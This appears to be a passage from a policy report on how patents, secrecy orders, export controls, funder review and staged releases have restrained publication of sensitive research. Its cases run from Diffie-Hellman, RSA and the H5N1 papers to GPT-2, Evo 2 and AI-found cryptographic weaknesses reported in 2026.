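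During the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, the American government used patents for control on a much larger scale. Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* describes how it tried to secure a patent monopoly over atomic energy. WVIA (2008) reports that one worry was that scientists who owned patents might try to control how others used their inventions, as Szilard had wanted to do.

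### Stanford's cryptographers and the arms export law

Until the 1970s, governments did most serious work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, regarded the technique as classified, even though Diffie and Hellman had found it without using any secret material.

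According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Joseph Meyer wrote in July 1977 to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that the society and the authors might be breaking arms export law. Journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress academic work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

Hellman and two doctoral students were due to present papers that October. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publishing was legal and that the university would defend him in court, but that it couldn't pay a fine or go to jail for him. The lawyer recommended against the students speaking because they weren't employees, so the university might find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. The students stood on stage while Hellman presented their work. A student in the same position today should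 probably ask which legal costs her university would cover before she puts her name on a risky paper.

The legal threat weakened in May 1978, when the Justice Department advised the White House that the export rules were unconstitutional insofar as they restrained private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas. The State Department later narrowed its interpretation of the rules.

### The RSA and Davida patents

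Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned the Stanford idea into a practical method called RSA. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people asked MIT for the technical report. MIT applied for an American patent that December, within the grace period, but it had already lost the foreign rights because of the magazine article.

MIT received the patent on RSA encryption in 1983 and licensed it exclusively to a company that the three inventors had founded. Until 2000, Americans needed a licence to use a method that people in other countries could use for free. The patent restricted use of the method without keeping it secret. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that used RSA without a licence, which led to a dispute with the company. The dispute eased in 1994, when MIT began distributing a version that the company accepted. Clifford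 Cocks, a British government mathematician, had discovered the method in 1973, and his agency kept this secret until 1997, but that didn't stop the three inventors from finding it too.

George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had a very different experience with an encryption device. The university filed the patent application in October 1977 through an affiliated foundation (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). This was almost certainly WARF, the Wisconsin patent foundation, whose patent counsel wrote of a secrecy order on "one of our applications" (Bremer, 1978, *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*). WARF's report to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the work, also lists a cipher by Davida and a colleague with a filing date of 3 October 1977 (Lorenz and Bremer, 1980, *Letter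 from Reuben H. Lorenz to Lucy Petitt*).

About six months after the filing, the patent office ordered Davida to keep the invention secret. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed it to anyone except federal agents. The office gave no reason and no end date. The standard text of such orders, which Bremer enclosed with his letter, forbids telling anyone who didn't already know about the invention, so Davida could not have explained it to a new student.

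Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. According to a declassified NSA history quoted on the page *Newly unclassified NSA document on cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), Inman requested that order himself, choosing to "err on the side of national security". Newspapers covered both cases widely. The patent office lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the scrambler's in October.

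WARF, the technology transfer office, had exposed the work to the order by filing for a patent, but it did not use the formal procedure for challenging the order. Bremer credited the Milwaukee campus's administrators with getting it lifted. WARF received the patent in May 1980 and was still looking for a company to license it that September.

### How filing a patent invites a secrecy order

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret for as long as the national interest requires. The office's staff check every application against lists of sensitive technologies from defence agencies. They show possible matches to the agencies, which decide whether to ask for an order. Officials gave figures for fiscal year 1979 at hearings published as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification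 of Private Ideas* (1981).

| Fiscal year 1979 | Applications |
|---|---|
| Received by the patent office | 107,409 |
| Shown to defence agencies | 4,829 |
| Put under a secrecy order | 243 |
| Put under an order without having arrived marked as classified | 43 |

Most of the orders covered work that was already classified, so they can't have surprised the inventors. The other 43 amount to about one order for every 2,500 applications. The number of orders in force has grown from about 3,500 in 1980 to more than 5,000 in recent years, but the published totals don't show how many concern AI.

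No office screens scientific papers this way. Researchers can post a paper without asking the government unless they work with classified information or have accepted limits in a contract or grant. Publishing also protects them from a later secrecy order, because little remains to keep secret. Bremer thought earlier publication was probably the most common ground for asking the government to lift an order. In fiscal 1979, agencies withdrew 15 orders after the patent office gave them further information, which can include evidence of publication.

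When a technology transfer office asks researchers to file a patent application before publishing, the government could stop the paper with a secrecy order in the time between the two. For the ordering method, if the university files on 12 May and the group posts the preprint on 17 May, the government has only five days to act, whereas the order against Davida took about six months. After the preprint is posted, an order could still cover details that appear only in the application, such as the best settings. A company that files but doesn't publish is exposed to an order for much longer.

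A secrecy order can also ruin a business. David Moore, who invented an explosive, testified that a 1956 order ended his talks with the chemical company DuPont. The law lets inventors claim compensation, but Moore was still in court over his claim in 1980. Founders who want a patent to show investors take a small risk of the same kind.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

The NSA also tried to influence publication through grants. In 1980 it told the NSF that results from research proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security if openly published, and suggested that the two men seek NSA funding instead. Adleman objected because he feared his work would become classified.

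The NSF funded both Adleman and Rivest. Adleman's grant required him to report anything that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing it. MIT objected to this wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a different version. It pointed out that it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

Meanwhile the American Council on Education had formed a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's top lawyer to find a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary scheme:

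1. The NSA invites authors to send it a manuscript when they submit it to a journal.
2. It returns the manuscript promptly, explaining any changes or delays it wants as far as it can.
3. An author who disagrees can go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal can ignore the outcome.

Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried instead that a major breakthrough might get out because journals reviewed papers at the same time as the agency did.

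By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. Inman later recalled that the review scheme lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. Davida had feared that review would become compulsory, but it never did.

Wallerstein warned that cryptography was an unusual case, with a few dozen researchers, fewer than 100 papers a year, and one government agency that understood the subject. AI research is much harder to review. If the NSA's rate of objection applied to the roughly 12,000 papers at five AI conferences in 2024, a reviewer would have to negotiate over more than 500 of them, and many would already be online as preprints.

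### The export exclusion for research meant for publication

Wallerstein wrote his history for a National Academies study of whether open science was helping the Soviet Union. The study recommended keeping most university research open. In September 1985 President Reagan adopted a similar policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covers federally funded fundamental research. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, this research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify work that national security requires it to control. Later administrations have reaffirmed the directive.

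The main American export regulations have a related exclusion for technology or software that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign student, even in an American laboratory, can count as an export and need a licence. Without the exclusion, a university would have to check what each foreign member of a research group was allowed to learn.

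A research group can lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls by accepting limits on publication. The regulations allow a sponsor to review a paper for its own confidential information or for patent rights if the review causes only a temporary delay, so the usual 90 days should be safe. If the contract lets the sponsor forbid publication, the results come under the export rules. Not every conversation about them then needs a licence, since many technologies are uncontrolled for most countries. But the university has to check, which gives its contract negotiators a strong reason to refuse a veto.

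The same rule creates a problem for researchers who withhold a result out of caution. Suppose the professor publishes the ordering method but decides that the trained model is too dangerous to release. The paper is outside the export rules, but the unpublished weights may not be. The US Commerce Department made a similar distinction in a January 2025 rule that controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. In May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule. Exempting published weights makes legal sense, because the government can hardly control the export of something anyone can download, but it leaves a laboratory that withholds dangerous weights with more regulation than one that publishes them.

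### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, submitted papers showing that altered H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The work could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but also help someone make one.

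In December 2011 the American government's biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish two flu papers, one from Fouchier and one from Kawaoka, without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The government had funded the research. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. In February participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and supported publishing them in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

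One reason for the reversal was that nobody had a system for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them, which the board had wanted officials to do. Export controls made this harder, because details left out of the papers would not have the protection that publication gives.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. European rules exempt basic scientific research, but the government argued that his work had a practical aim. Fouchier obtained the licence under protest. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, and an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether he had needed a licence. A scientist can therefore believe that an exemption covers her paper and learn just before publication that her government disagrees.

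Neither university's technology transfer office is known to have had a say. In 2014 the US government required universities that received federal research money to set up committees to review work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. These committees review projects while they are under way, so they have more options than a journal that receives a finished paper. No equivalent requirement covered AI models.

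### Using patents to restrain gene drives

A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. It could eliminate malaria-carrying mosquitoes but also harm other species unintentionally. In 2014 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at Harvard described how to build one with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and published the idea before trying it so that other people could discuss the risks first.

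Harvard applied for a patent on Esvelt's method. Szilard had used a patent to keep an idea secret, but Esvelt's method was already public, and he said he wanted to use the patent to make other researchers disclose their plans before starting experiments.

This approach gives the technology transfer office real power, because the university usually owns the patent and sets the licence terms. For example, when the Broad Institute, a research centre founded by MIT and Harvard, licensed CRISPR patents to the agricultural company Monsanto in 2016, it barred Monsanto from using them for gene drives, seeds engineered to be sterile, or tobacco products meant for smoking.

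A company like Monsanto will probably obey such terms, since it has a lot to lose in court, but the terms do much less to restrain a hostile government or a careless foreign laboratory. A patent lasts about 20 years, applies only in the countries that granted it, and works only if the owner notices a violation and sues. Other researchers can also reach the same idea independently, as Valentino Gantz and Ethan Bier at the University of California, San Diego, did when they built a CRISPR gene drive in fruit flies and published it in 2015.

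Patents suit AI even less well, since courts often doubt AI patents and infringement is hard to detect. If a university had patented the ordering method and licensed it only to companies that agreed to safety tests, it would still have published the method in its patent application. Licences that forbid harmful uses of model weights are similarly hard to enforce once people have downloaded the weights.

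### GPT-2 and Evo 2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It released a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released two intermediate versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

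People at universities could undo OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the largest version of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had reproduced the model and would release it, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently studied computer science at Brown University, released a model of the same size, which they estimated would cost about $50,000 to train. Nobody is known to have consulted a technology transfer office in either case.

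OpenAI also gave several research groups, including ones at Cornell and the University of Texas at Austin, early access to GPT-2 to study misuse. A university office usually has to approve such agreements, so university rules could have slowed this safety research. GPT-2's risks look small beside those of current models. Its staged release gave people nine months to prepare, but a similar delay would work today only if nobody else could afford to make an equivalent model.

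Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, released in February 2025 with researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, the University of California, San Francisco, and Nvidia. They trained it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from across the tree of life, but tried to make it safe to release by leaving out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. They then published the weights, code and training data. The model did poorly on the excluded viruses.

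Leaving certain viral sequences out of Evo 2's training data let the group be almost completely open while withholding a dangerous ability. The safeguard is limited because anyone with the weights can continue the training, and later in 2025 other researchers reported restoring some of the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on viral sequences. That takes some skill, computing power and a suitable data set, so the omission may still deter casual misuse. The method works only if developers can tell in advance which data are dangerous. That is easier with viruses than with the ordering method, which would help someone train any kind of model.

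### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies faced the question that had divided Stanford and the NSA. That July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-discovered results on lattice cryptography, a leading approach to encryption that should resist quantum computers.

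Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and said they were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography.

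*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says the administration coordinated its public response with the companies. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes how the NSA has disputed reports that it asked AI companies to pause this research.

The day before the joint statement, the MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her on this point. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. But her argument also fits the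 history of RSA, which Cocks's agency kept secret for more than two decades while others found it in four years.

The case for withholding the methods is strong while banks, governments and websites still depend on the weak systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems in the first half of 2027, but many organisations will take longer. Goldwasser also argues that trust in cryptography comes from open research, peer review and repeated attack. Academics can't check methods they haven't seen, and the companies have given no date for publishing theirs. The decision would be easier to judge if the companies said what would have to happen before they publish.

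A university cryptographer who found the same weakness and faced no restrictions from a funder or employer would be freer to decide for herself how to handle it. She could warn the affected organisations, wait for them to act and then publish. Her technology transfer office would probably take little interest, since an attack on existing encryption is hard to sell.

Academics who look for new attacks on widely used cryptography might have trouble using commercial AI models for their research. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. Unless the companies make exceptions for academics, these safeguards could block legitimate work before there is a result to publish.
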